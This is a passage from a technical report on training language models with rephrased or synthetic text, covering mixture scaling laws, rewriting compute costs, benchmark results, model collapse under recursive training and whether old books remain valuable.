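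If "scarce" means hard to get, books are far scarcer than web pages. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported in June that the startup Essential AI had released a web dataset of 24 trillion tokens. That is 100 times the size of Harvard's book collection, whose license at first ruled out commercial use. Google has about 40 times as much book text as Harvard has released. If buying and scanning a used book costs $20, a rival would have to spend about $800 million to match Google's 40 million books, even if it could find them all for sale.

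If "scarce" means that one more unit would improve a model a lot, token counts can only show how valuable books would have to be to count as scarce. The corrected scaling law predicts that adding all of Google's books (9.8 trillion tokens) to the 700-billion-parameter model's 14 trillion tokens of training text would lower its loss by about 0.006. That is roughly a quarter of the difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla, and about half the gain from making four passes over the original text. To match the repetition, each book token would have to be worth about four average tokens.

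## Rephrased text against human text in controlled training runs

Developers can have a model rewrite text they already own for far less than the price of new books. Whether that is a good substitute depends on how much a model learns from a rewritten token compared with a human one. In October 2026, Roberts and colleagues published the most thorough measurements of this so far, along with a scaling law for mixtures of human and rewritten text. They tested the law in one setting where the developer has more human text than the model being trained can use, and in another where there are only 5 billion human tokens and the rewriting model was trained on those same tokens.

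### A scaling law for mixtures

The law has four terms:

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E(R) + F

The first two are the usual penalties for limited model size and limited text. D is the total number of training tokens, both human and rewritten, and R is the fraction of those tokens that are rewrites. The loss L is in bits per byte.

E(R) replaces the constant E of Hoffmann and colleagues, the loss that no amount of text or model size can remove. Here it depends on the mixture, because a model that trains on a lopsided mixture will predict some kinds of text badly however large it gets:

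E(R) = E0 − λ1 × ln(1 − (1 − ρ1)R) − λ2 × ln(ρ2 + (1 − ρ2)R)

λ1 stands for the part of the test text that human training text covers better than rewrites do, and ρ1 for how common such text is among the rewrites, relative to the human text. λ2 and ρ2 are the equivalents for test text that the rewrites cover better. As R rises, the first logarithm pushes the loss up, since the model gets less human text, and the second pulls it down. The best mixture is the point where the two effects balance.

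F is a penalty for repeating human text:

F = P × (1 − R)^s × ((1 − R)D/T − 1)

T is the number of distinct human tokens, so (1 − R)D/T is the number of passes over them. F is zero until the first pass is complete. P and s are fitted constants.

R does not appear in the terms for model size and amount of text. This builds in the assumption that rewrites change the loss a model approaches as it grows, but not how fast the loss falls towards that value. The results fit this assumption well, as the improvement from a given rewrite fraction was nearly the same at nine training budgets, the largest of them 3,333 times the smallest.

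### What rewriting costs

Rewriting uses computing too, and Roberts and colleagues count it in the total:

C = 6ND + 4N_r × R × D

Training takes 6ND operations, as before. The rewriter has N_r parameters and produces R × D tokens. If the original and the new version are equally long, the rewriter uses about 2N_r operations per rewritten token to read the original and about 2N_r to write the new version.

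The largest model in these runs had 21.9 billion parameters and trained on 76 billion tokens, 32% of them rewrites by SmolLM2, which has 1.71 billion parameters. Training took 6 × 21.9 billion × 76 billion operations, or about 10^22. Rewriting took 4 × 1.71 billion × 0.32 × 76 billion, or about 1.7 × 10^20, which added only 1.7% to the training compute. If the rewriter were as large as the model being trained, the percentage added would be two-thirds of the percentage of tokens that are rewrites, whatever the model's size. Rewriting would then add 21% if 32% of the tokens were rewrites, and 67% if all of them were.

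The formula leaves out the compute used to train the rewriter. Training SmolLM2 took about 1.1 × 10^23 operations, eleven times as many as the 22-billion-parameter run. Anyone can download SmolLM2, but a laboratory that wants a rewriter better than any existing model has to train it first. On the other hand, the formula counts the full compute for generating the rewrites in every run, even though a developer can reuse the same rewrites in many runs.

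### Results with plentiful human text

For the first situation, Roberts and colleagues took human text from FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages, and dropped every page archived in 2023 or later to keep out text written by chatbots. They took the rewrites from FinePhrase, the collection of tutorials, tables and other rewrites by SmolLM2. They trained about 600 small models on mixes with eleven different fractions of rewritten text and fitted the law to the results.

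The best rewrite fraction rose from under 10% at the smallest budget to 32% at 10^22 operations, mostly because rewriting takes less compute relative to training as models get larger. At the smallest budget, the best model size is only about 290 million parameters, so producing a rewritten token takes almost four times as much compute as training on it. For the 22-billion-parameter model, producing the token takes about 5% as much compute as training on it. If rewriting took no compute, the best fraction under the law would be 33% at any budget.

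They then trained four models with 21.9 billion parameters, using 33 times as much compute as the largest run used to make the forecast. The model trained on 32% rewrites had the lowest loss of the four, within 1.1% of the forecast.

| Rewrite fraction | Fitted E(R) | Measured loss, 22 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.806 | 1.061 |
| 10% | 0.730 | no run |
| 32% | 0.723 | 0.983 |
| 50% | 0.725 | 0.988 |
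| 100% | 0.790 | 1.052 |

According to the fitted curve, making rewrites 10% of the training data gives about nine-tenths of the possible gain. Varying their share between 32% and 50% makes little difference. A model trained only on rewrites gets almost none of the gain.

By the same fit, a model trained only on FineWeb-Edu would need about five times as many tokens to match the 32% mixture. A second fit, to a slightly different set of runs, gives twelve times, so the multiple is very uncertain. The 22-billion-parameter models were trained on only 3.5 tokens per parameter, far fewer than developers use in practice.

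### Which texts improved

The drop from 1.061 to 0.983 is an equally weighted average over the 16 collections in a test called Paloma. The collections form four rough groups, and almost all the improvement is in three of them.

| Test text | Collections | Loss, human text only | Loss, 32% rewrites | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming languages | 1 | 1.106 | 0.694 | 33% |
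| Social media and forums | 5 | 1.535 | 1.427 | 43% |
| Broad mixtures (RedPajama and Dolma) | 2 | 0.911 | 0.790 | 20% |
| Web pages, Wikipedia, news and papers | 8 | 0.797 | 0.791 | 4% |

Half the collections contributed 4% of the gain. On C4, a standard collection of web pages, the mixture (0.828) did slightly worse than human text alone (0.827).

The result on code mostly reflects how little code FineWeb-Edu contains. Roberts and colleagues sorted the lines of 6,000 of its documents by type and found practically no code. Only 0.8% of lines were code even in the rewritten tutorials, but that was enough to help a model that had trained on almost none. A developer who wanted a lower loss on code would add human-written programs, and these four runs don't compare rewrites with that option.

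The reason tutorials and tables help a model predict forum posts is less clear. Rewrites tended to help most on the collections that the model trained only on human text predicted worst, but with only 16 collections, this pattern could be chance.

The gain also nearly disappears when models are scored on answering questions. On tests of school science, everyday situations and the subjects in MMLU, the human-only model got 61.9% right and the model trained on the 32% mixture got 62.2%. On MMLU alone, the model trained with 50% rewrites scored 44.4%, against 44.9% for the human-only model. At this model size, rewriting educational web pages greatly improved predictions of code and informal writing but hardly changed how often the model answered questions correctly.

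### Better seed text leaves less to gain

Roberts and colleagues repeated the experiment with DCLM, another collection of web pages. DCLM is a better source for this purpose, since models trained on it had a lower Paloma loss than similar models trained on FineWeb-Edu in all 77 comparisons. With DCLM, the best rewrite fraction fell to about 8%, and the gain from rewriting fell from 0.08 to 0.006 bits per byte. The models were small, with 550 million and 669 million parameters, and the results don't include the cost of rewriting.

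A formula they fitted to human text from DCLM gives a loss of about 0.91 for a model with 21.9 billion parameters trained on 76 billion tokens. That would be 0.15 lower than the human-only result on FineWeb-Edu, a gap about twice as large as the improvement from rewriting. The formula depends on a single DCLM run at that scale, but it suggests developers should choose their human text carefully before rewriting any of it.

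Niklaus and colleagues found similar results. When they replaced half of the educational pages with tutorials made from such pages, their model's average score rose by 2.48 points. With DCLM, the same change lowered the score by 0.08 points. Tutorials were the weakest of their four new formats, so another format might have done better.

Good seed text still produces better rewrites. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data-curation company Datology AI, compares rewrites of carefully filtered web pages with rewrites of random ones. Each set was mixed with the same filtered pages to train a model with 1 billion parameters. The model averaged 49.2% on 14 tests with the better seed text and 48.6% with the worse. These findings are compatible because the best seed text can produce the best final model even if rewriting it adds less. If books are as well edited as their advocates say, rewriting them may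 add less than rewriting web pages does, though none of these studies tested this.

### How much to mix in

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had reported the figure of about 30% a year earlier, in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, and used Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, to rewrite unfiltered Common Crawl pages either in clear, Wikipedia-like prose or as questions and answers. Training on rewrites alone was no better than training on the original pages, but a mixture of one-third rewrites and two-thirds human text reached the same loss five to ten times faster in long runs.

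In a finer search, the best share of Wikipedia-like prose was about 30% at every scale tested. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% in small runs towards 30% in larger ones. Textbook chapters that the model wrote from a topic, without a source document, were much less useful, and their best share in small runs was often below 5%.

The speed-up is large partly because the human text was poor. Kang and colleagues liken rewriting pages as clean prose to aggressive filtering, but their baseline did not include filtered pages, which any serious developer would use.

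Niklaus and colleagues found that a much higher share of rewrites worked best. They tested shares from 10% to 90% and got their best average score, 16.8, with between 60% and 80% rewrites. The results probably differ because Kang's team measured loss on varied human text, while Niklaus and colleagues used question-answering and reasoning tests. Roberts and colleagues also found that the best share depended on the test, even within a single set of models. Ignoring the resources needed for rewriting, the best share was 33% for the Paloma texts, 77% for predicting the answers to knowledge questions, and 100% for mathematics and code.

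High scores on such tests may partly reflect the tests' format. Rewriting pages as tables, each followed by a question, raised the score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, by 18.72 points over DCLM. That gain alone adds about 1.6 points to an average over twelve tests, while the four formats produced with the same rewriter gained 2.8 points on average. A model trained to find answers in short passages will do well on a test of that skill. Niklaus and colleagues warn readers not to confuse this effect with a general improvement in training text.

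The same models did worse than DCLM on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and on PIQA, which tests practical physical sense. The table format scored 7.66 on HellaSwag, compared with 9.25 for DCLM. Roberts and colleagues also found that HellaSwag results were best when less than 10% of the training data was rewritten text. When Niklaus and colleagues removed all human text, scores fell for all four formats, by 0.11 points for mathematical problems and 1.98 for tutorials. Scores fell mainly on tests of everyday language.

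### Whether rewrites stop helping large models

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, came to a much less favorable conclusion. They projected that rephrasing becomes ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more when human text is abundant. Their law replaces D, the number of training tokens, with:

D + η × D'

Here D is the amount of human text, and D' is the amount of text a developer derives from it by rephrasing or repeating it. The value of a derived token relative to a new human one is η, which lies between 0 and 1. η falls as D' grows, so there is a limit to what rewrites can add, however many are made.

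At 20 human tokens per parameter, the fit implies that an unlimited supply of rewrites would help a model with 30 million parameters no more than adding about 35 times the existing human text. This limit falls to 0.7 times for 600 million parameters and 0.03 times, or 3%, for 7 billion. The largest model Qin and colleagues trained had 600 million parameters, so the figure for 7 billion is a long extrapolation.

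The 22-billion-parameter run seems to contradict the law of Qin and colleagues. The rewriter can't be the reason, since both teams used SmolLM2 and similar formats. One difference is in the formulas. In the law of Qin and colleagues, η can't exceed 1, so replacing human text with rewrites can never lower the loss. Roberts and colleagues replaced human text with rewrites while keeping the total at 76 billion tokens, and the loss fell.

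The test text probably matters more. Qin's team measured loss on unseen documents from Dolma-3, the collection they trained on. Under the law of Roberts and colleagues, rewrites can hurt but not help when the test text is the same kind as the human training text, because human text alone is then the ideal preparation. Rewrites help when the test includes kinds of text that the human collection covers poorly. On the eight Paloma collections closest to ordinary web and reference text, rewrites improved the 22-billion-parameter model by less than 0.01 bits per byte, fairly close to what Qin's law would suggest.

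There is some evidence against this explanation. Qin and colleagues also gave their models a range of standard tests, and a model's scores depended only on its loss, however it had reached that loss. If rewrites helped mainly on unfamiliar kinds of text, they should have raised some scores by more than the loss implied.

Other results on model size are mixed. Kang and colleagues found signs that synthetic text helps larger models less when the amount of training text is fixed at 50 billion tokens. Datology AI reports that models trained with its rewritten text beat models trained on RedPajama by a similar margin at each size (6.7 points at 1 billion parameters, 7.3 at 3 billion and 7.1 at 8 billion). But RedPajama is a lightly filtered open collection, while the company rewrote text from a high-quality part of DCLM, so the lead reflects better source text as well as rewriting.

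### Results with only 5 billion human tokens

The second situation is closer to that of a leading laboratory, which has no stronger model to do the rewriting. Roberts and colleagues took 5 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and trained models with 550 million, 837 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Each model had its own rewriter of the same size, trained for one pass over the same tokens. They set compute budgets equivalent to between 3 and 24 training passes over the human text, and counted the compute used for rewriting.

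At every model size, the best mixture of human text and rewrites had a lower loss than the best run on human text alone. For the model with 3 billion parameters, the best share of rewrites among those tested rose from 13% of training tokens at the smallest budget to 71% at the largest. Based on the paper's cost formula, the best run at the largest budget used about 81 billion tokens. These included 4.7 passes over the human text and 58 billion tokens of rewrites, enough for almost twelve versions of the whole collection.

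| Training text, 3 billion parameters, largest budget | Loss |
|---|---|
| Human text only, at the end of training | 1.512 |
| Human text only, at the best point during training | 1.241 |
| Rewrites only, at the best point during training | 1.264 |
| 71% rewrites, at the end of training | about 1.165 |

The mixture should be compared with 1.241, since a sensible developer would stop training before the model got worse. It is still better by about 0.08. The best fraction of rewrites again rises with the budget, but for a different reason than with plentiful text. Extra computing must go into either more passes over the same pages or more rewrites, and repetition soon harms the model.

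Tuning the human-only runs for heavy repetition might narrow the gap. Roberts and colleagues did not do this, because they chose their settings with a small model and 2.5 billion tokens, then scaled them up. Kim and colleagues had shown that very strong weight decay lets models benefit from many more passes over the same data.

The benefit also depended on the task. Mixtures did better at every budget on mathematics and code. On knowledge questions, human text alone was best for the 3-billion-parameter model until the budget passed 6, and for the two middle sizes until it passed 9. For the smallest model, human text alone was best at all but one budget.

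### Whether the gains come from a stronger teacher

SmolLM2 had been trained on 11 trillion tokens, including collections of code and mathematics that FineWeb-Edu largely lacks. Its rewrites could therefore include information that was not in the seed text. Roberts and colleagues suggest this for mathematics and code, where models did best when trained on no human text.

They also point out that a model can outperform the one that wrote its training text. Their 22-billion-parameter model had a lower loss than the instruction-tuned version of SmolLM2, which wrote the text, on 10 of the 16 Paloma collections, with about a tenth as much training computation. But instruction tuning usually makes a model worse at plain prediction, and the original SmolLM2 had a lower loss than the larger model on 13 of the 16.

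The runs with 5 billion tokens are a better test because the rewriter had little outside knowledge. To teach it to follow a rewriting instruction, Roberts and colleagues gave it 7 million tokens of examples written by GLM-5.2, a much stronger model. These examples equaled about 0.14% of the seed text. When two other models judged the results, even the best of these rewriters won only 39% of comparisons with SmolLM2, but its rewrites still improved the models trained on them.

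Using a larger rewriter with the same 5 billion tokens made little difference. When the 1-billion-parameter model trained on text from the 3-billion-parameter rewriter, the best mixtures closed at most 22% of the gap between the two sizes. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter rewriter was better than a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter rewriter was no better than the 8-billion-parameter one and was worse for Wikipedia-like prose.

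Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, used no outside teacher model. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a fixed set of web pages, searched the set for pairs of pages on related subjects, and trained the model to produce the second page of a pair when given the first. They then gave it pages from the whole set and collected what it wrote. From a forum post about coffeehouses in San Diego, it produced an essay on espresso machines and an article comparing the city's cafés with New York's. The method goes further than rephrasing because it produces new documents on a shared theme.

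In the smaller experiment, each model trained for 200 billion tokens. The first repeated 10 billion tokens of human text 20 times. The second repeated the same text 12.5 times and also trained on 75 billion synthetic tokens. The third had 200 billion different human tokens. In the larger experiment, each model trained for a trillion tokens. The first two had 50 billion human tokens, and the third had all 482 billion different human tokens that were available.

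| Average accuracy on six question tests | Smaller experiment | Larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Human text, repeated 20 times | 47.66% | 55.35% |
| Human text and the model's own synthetic text | 49.98% | 56.19% |
| Much more human text | 53.20% | 57.08% |

The synthetic text produced 42% as much gain as new human text in the smaller experiment and 48% as much in the larger. But in the larger experiment, perplexity on unseen web text fell by only 0.02 with synthetic text, compared with 0.12 with new human text. Yang and colleagues matched the models by training tokens and did not count the computing used to generate the synthetic pages.

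An automated check also found factual errors in 15.1% of their model's documents in the smaller experiment and 8.7% in the larger, compared with 1.8% of real pages. Test scores still improved, presumably because most of what a model learns from such text is more general than any one fact.

So part of the benefit of synthetic text doesn't depend on a stronger teacher. A stronger teacher probably helps most with subjects the seed text barely covers, such as code in a collection of educational pages.

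### Rewrites against human text the model has not seen

A developer deciding whether to buy books needs to know how rewrites compare with new human text. Much of the evidence above instead compares rewrites with repeated text or with more pages from the same source. Yang and colleagues did test new text, and it was about twice as good as the synthetic text.

Datology AI got the opposite result with a model of 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens.

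| Training text | Average on 14 tests |
|---|---|
| 10 billion human tokens, used twice | 45.5% |
| 10 billion human tokens and 10 billion of plain continuations by a model | 46.2% |
| 20 billion different human tokens | 46.2% |
| Half human text, half BeyondWeb rewrites | 50.4% |

Another 10 billion tokens of human text added 0.7 points and the company's rewrites added 4.9, but the human text was an unusually weak comparison. To create a shortage, the company had cut every paragraph in half and kept the second part. The added human text was the missing first halves, which shared their subjects, authors and style with the text the model already had. A collection of unseen books would add far more variety. The company also acknowledges that the model that wrote the continuations had trained on much more than 20 billion tokens, and so may have added knowledge from that training.

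The two experiments also used different kinds of synthetic text. Datology AI had a capable outside model rewrite pages in formats that suit the tests, while Yang's team used a model trained only on the seed text. None of the six studies compares rewrites with an equal amount of text from unseen books. Their seed text is mostly web pages, and Yang's team removed every document longer than 4,096 tokens, which excludes whole books. None of the 16 Paloma collections consists of books either, so a model could get much better at predicting books without much effect on its average across the collections.

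The smaller experiment by Yang and colleagues included the nearest thing to a test of new facts, a set of short factual questions called WebQS. The model trained repeatedly on the same 10 billion tokens answered 8.56% of the questions correctly. Training with synthetic text raised that score by 3.74 percentage points, and training with new human-written pages raised it by 10.83. In the larger experiment, where the baseline score was already 19.34%, neither raised it by more than 0.6 points.

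## What is lost when models learn from model output

In the experiments on rephrasing, a model rewrote human text once and another model learned from the result. Researchers have also studied repeated rounds, in which each new model learns from text the previous one wrote. Model collapse, the best-known objection to synthetic text, can then worsen with each round.

### How a rare word disappears

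Suppose a model writes a sample of 1,000 words, choosing each one independently, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that any given word is "weir". *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) gives the chance that a sample lacks a word as (1 − p)^M, where p is the word's frequency and M is the number of words in the sample. Here that is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If the sample lacks "weir", a second model trained only on that sample can't learn the word, and neither can any later model trained only on the second one's output. For a word ten times as common, the chance that the sample lacks it is less than 1 in 20,000.

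This process doesn't favor common words, and a rare word keeps its frequency on average because some samples contain it two or three times. Its count can recover after falling, unless it reaches zero. Riis points out that population geneticists use the same mathematics to describe how a rare gene variant can die out by chance in a small population.

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) calculates how long a word lasts if every round replaces the previous text with the same amount of newly generated text. Its formula gives these chances of survival.

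| Times the word occurs in the human text | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

A word that occurs ten times as often lasts about ten times as long. These figures describe a program that only counts words. A neural network never gives a possible token a probability of exactly zero, so the table is a better guide to the order in which words disappear than to how quickly they do.

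Phrases tend to disappear before individual words do. Riis fitted a simple model, which predicts each word from the two before it, to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 120,000 tokens and he refitted it to them. As rare three-word sequences vanished, the model predicted more and more words from only one previous word, and its prose became more generic. A fact can disappear in the same way even if all its words survive. A parish's name, the word "flood" and a year may each be common in the training text, but the text gives the date of the flood only where they appear together.

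Developers also remove rare text deliberately. To avoid nonsense, they often restrict a model to the most likely next tokens, such as those that together make up 90% of the probability. Tokens outside that group then cannot appear, however much text the model writes. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) analyzed both causes and tested them on arithmetic. They trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Among random pairs, the answer is 10 about once in 165 cases and 100 about once in 16,000. The model's output lacked the rarer answers, and a second model trained on that output failed to learn some answers that a model trained on the original examples had learned.

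For a learner that only memorizes, they derived a formula for the error:

Error ≈ T^(−c) + T0^(−c)

T is the amount of synthetic text the student trains on, T0 is the amount of human text its teacher trained on, and c depends on how common rare items are. Generating more synthetic text shrinks only the first term. The second term depends entirely on how much human text the teacher had, and it sets a limit on how well the student can do.

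### The original experiment

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) brought the problem to wide attention. It distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses rare material, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

They started with OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model pretrained by Meta, and trained it further on a small set of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They trained the next model on these continuations, which formed a dataset as large as the original, and repeated the cycle for nine generations. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real test articles (lower is better). When they kept none of the original articles, later models were 20 to 28 points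 worse. When they mixed in a random 10% of the originals each time, the decline was minor.

One prompt was a passage about who designed medieval church towers. The first model continued with muddled sentences about Revival architecture. By the fifth generation the continuation was a list of languages, and by the ninth it was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Variety fell as the later models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but errors also accumulated, including text that the first model would never have produced. Penalizing repeated phrases did not help and doubled the perplexity.

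Their use of beam search to generate text probably sped up the loss. Beam search compares several continuations and keeps the most probable, so it leaves out unusual wording even when the model has learned it. But they passed on only the best-performing model from each generation, and they argue that collapse could be worse in practice.

### Keeping the human text

The original experiment mostly discarded human text after the first round, which no developer has reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared that procedure with adding each model's output to the existing collection. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new set of the same size. Loss rose with every round when the new stories replaced the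 old ones, but for every model size they tried, it stayed the same or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

The models that kept the old stories also had more text to train on. To check whether the extra text explained the result, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models on entirely synthetic text that grew by the same amount each round. Loss still rose, though more slowly. They also proved a corresponding result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of learning. The error after 100 rounds, as a multiple of the error after the first, is roughly as follows.

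| Training data in each round | Sum that gives the error | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest output only, same size | 1 + 1 + 1 + … | 100 |
| Latest output only, growing each round | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … | 5.2 |
| Original data and all output so far | 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … | 1.6 |

The third sum never exceeds 1.65, regardless of the number of rounds, while the second keeps growing slowly without limit. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, similarly concluded that when models train on synthetic data alone, the sample size must grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds to avoid collapse.

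A stable average doesn't guarantee that rare material survives. Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that generates faces. Even when they kept the original photographs, the error rose slowly and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. Their language experiment was also an easy test of whether rare material survives, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written its original text, TinyStories, which has a small vocabulary and few rare facts to lose.

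### Whether 1% is enough to do harm

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, made the most alarming claim, that collapse can occur when as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic. They also studied linear regression. In the simplest case, the error on real data is approximately:

Error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and σ² is the noise in the data. The share of synthetic examples is p, and c² measures how much their answers differ from the real ones. As the training set grows, the first term falls towards zero but the second stays constant. More data therefore eventually stops helping, which Dohmatob and colleagues call collapse.

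How much that second term matters depends on its size, which is 0.01% of c² when the synthetic share is 1% and 9% of c² when the share is 30%. A developer whose training data is 1% synthetic might need an enormous training set before noticing any harm.

This result doesn't contradict the one from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who used "collapse" to mean an error that keeps growing. If a model's error settles a little above what human text alone would give, the model has collapsed by the definition used here but not by theirs. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of "collapse" in 28 publications. Schaeffer had also worked on the TinyStories experiment, so he is not neutral, but the definitions do conflict.

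The two results also assume different faults in the synthetic text. In *Strong Model Collapse*, synthetic examples give systematically wrong answers, and the model is tested only on real data. *A Tale of Tails*, by much the same team, assumes that synthetic examples are correct but that rare ones are missing. There, even a small share of human text eventually lets the model resume improving, though with half the share it takes twice as long. This suggests that false statements do more lasting harm than omissions. A rewritten page that leaves out one of an architect's clients does little harm if the original page is also in the training set, but if the rewrite adds a false client, the model has to learn from two pages that disagree.

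Dohmatob and colleagues also tested small language models. They had a 124-million-parameter model write stories, then mixed these with the stories it had been trained on. Moderate amounts of the generated stories slowed the improvement from training on more text. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually but did not observe that in this experiment. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives a less pessimistic result from a statistical model of language. In that model, training on synthetic text alone always led to collapse, but keeping the share of synthetic text below a certain level could prevent it.

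### Tests closer to real pretraining

In practice, developers usually pass text through a model once or twice and keep the originals. Kang and colleagues tested a single round of training on model output, using models much larger than those in the collapse experiments. They found no sign of collapse from rephrased web pages, even when they extrapolated to 8 trillion tokens. Training on textbooks that a model wrote from an outline did show the pattern that collapse theory predicts. A model with 1 billion parameters overtook one trained on web pages alone after about 20 billion tokens when a third of its training text came from such textbooks, but stayed behind when two-thirds did.

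The study also found that the loss was higher when words that were frequent in the test texts were rare or absent in a training set. No training set covered all of these words. Unfiltered web pages had the widest vocabulary and matched the test texts most closely, but they did not produce the best models. A mixture with fewer rare words could produce a better model because its text was better in other ways.

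Average scores can hide losses, though. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) tests Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems, using a method from educational testing that estimates which individual skills a student has mastered. After further training on accumulated synthetic data, the model tended to improve at skills it was already good at and get worse at those it had barely learned. This was a later stage of training, so the result may not carry over to pretraining, but it fits the theory that weakly supported material is lost first.

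Schaeffer and colleagues think a catastrophic collapse is unlikely. By one formula, the number of training rounds before only one word is left grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, so humanity could train trillions of models before noticing. That is not very reassuring, since a model would be useless long before then. They do expect some rare material to disappear, but they say nobody knows how much or how quickly.

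### Whether old books are the remedy

The risk of collapse is a weak reason to pay for books printed before 2022. It justifies keeping a large stock of human text, but developers already have one. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading laboratories collected their web data when people still wrote nearly all of it. Shumailov and colleagues recommended preserving access to web pages gathered before AI writing became common, but did not single out books.

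Choosing web pages by date is also easy, and Roberts and colleagues did it for their scaling law. A developer can select trillions of tokens this way at almost no cost, far more than a million books contain.

Filtering by date works only for old material. To cover recent events, a developer has to use recent pages and try to remove the ones a model wrote. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) tests this approach with the kind of repeated training Shumailov and colleagues used and finds that detection can prevent the decline.

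An imperfect detector can still help. Suppose models wrote 10% of new pages, and a detector removes 90% of those but also mistakenly removes 5% of the human pages. The share of synthetic text drops to about 1.2%. The lasting error in *Strong Model Collapse* depends on the square of that share, so the error falls by a factor of about 75. Losing the human pages may be the more serious problem. If the detector tends to reject one kind of human writing, such as prose by second-language writers, the filter itself reduces variety.

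People also choose which machine-written text to publish on the web, and Riis shows mathematically that this choice affects which patterns persist in public text. If people publish whatever a model typically writes, public text drifts towards patterns that a simpler model could have produced, but more complex patterns can persist if people publish mainly what is correct, good or new. He also points out that a programmer who posts only the finished code leaves out the failed attempts from which a later model might have learned to debug.

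Old books could still be worth buying for facts that never appeared online, but a newer book, such as a local history from 2024, would serve just as well if a person researched and wrote it.

### What rewriting can and cannot add

A more general argument against synthetic text comes from information theory. Let W be the facts about the world, T a source text, M the model that rewrites it and S the synthetic text. The rewrite depends on the world only through the source text and the model. A theorem called the data processing inequality then gives:

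I(W; S) ≤ I(W; T, M)

I(W; S) is how much information the synthetic text contains about the world. It can't exceed what the source text and the model contain together. If a parish history misprints the year of a flood, a hundred rewrites will repeat the wrong year unless the model learned the right one somewhere else. The formula includes M, the model, because it may have learned the right year from another text in which someone recorded it, and the rewrite can then contain more information than its source.

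Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, accept the theorem but argue that it is the wrong one to use, because it assumes a learner with unlimited computing power. For example, 54,173,879 is the product of two primes, 7,919 and 6,841. The product determines its factors, so by the standard definition, a page that lists the factors adds no information to a page that gives only the product. But the list is still useful to a reader who can't work out the factors.

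Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself. It used no human games, only the rules, which take very little space to write down. By the usual measures its training produced almost no information, yet the resulting network is large and plays extremely well, using information that came from computation.

Epiplexity is a proposed measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. It leaves out whatever that learner cannot predict. It can be estimated roughly by training a model on the data and taking the area between its loss curve and its final loss. Data from which the model keeps learning for a long time scores high, while pure noise scores close to zero because the loss hardly falls. A high score doesn't guarantee that a model will do well on any particular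 task.

The reply is convincing for methods and patterns, such as the reasoning steps NVIDIA's model wrote out for chemistry questions. It also helps explain how the student model in Kim and colleagues' experiment could outperform its teacher.

Finzi and colleagues use files of randomly generated passwords for software as an example of data with many unpredictable details and almost no structure to learn. The date of a flood in one parish is an isolated fact, much like such a password. A book of such facts would score low on their measure of learnable structure, which is a reason to expect little general ability from it. But a person who asks the model about the flood still needs the date.

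### How much variety synthetic text loses

*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) directly compared the variety of human and synthetic text. Human text scored 89.15 for variety of wording, while synthetic text averaged 79.60. Larger models did not do better, with averages of 82.30 for small models, 80.27 for medium ones and 82.01 for large ones. As texts got longer, the number of different words also grew much faster in human text. Variety of meaning was closer, at 0.971 for human text and 0.951 for synthetic, so the models covered nearly as wide a range of subjects but used a narrower range of words. These texts were for fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which models learn to follow instructions, and the results may differ for rephrased web pages.

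Varying the prompts can reduce repetition. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) describes a set of children's stories generated from prompts that varied according to a list of parameters. These stories repeated themselves less than those in TinyStories, which often reused the same phrases. The measure was the share of distinct word sequences in a story, for sequences of one to ten words.

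Datology AI reports that synthetic text generated with a single method helps early in pretraining but then adds less and less. With several methods, a model with 1 billion parameters kept improving even after training on about 50 times the efficient amount of text. Tramel similarly advises using several methods.

The settings used to generate text also matter. One of these is temperature, which controls how strongly a model favors likely tokens. In the TinyStories experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, when new stories replaced old ones, loss rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0, because a low temperature makes common wording even more common. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) reports that more varied synthetic text improved the next model, unless the text also differed too much from the human text the model was meant to learn.

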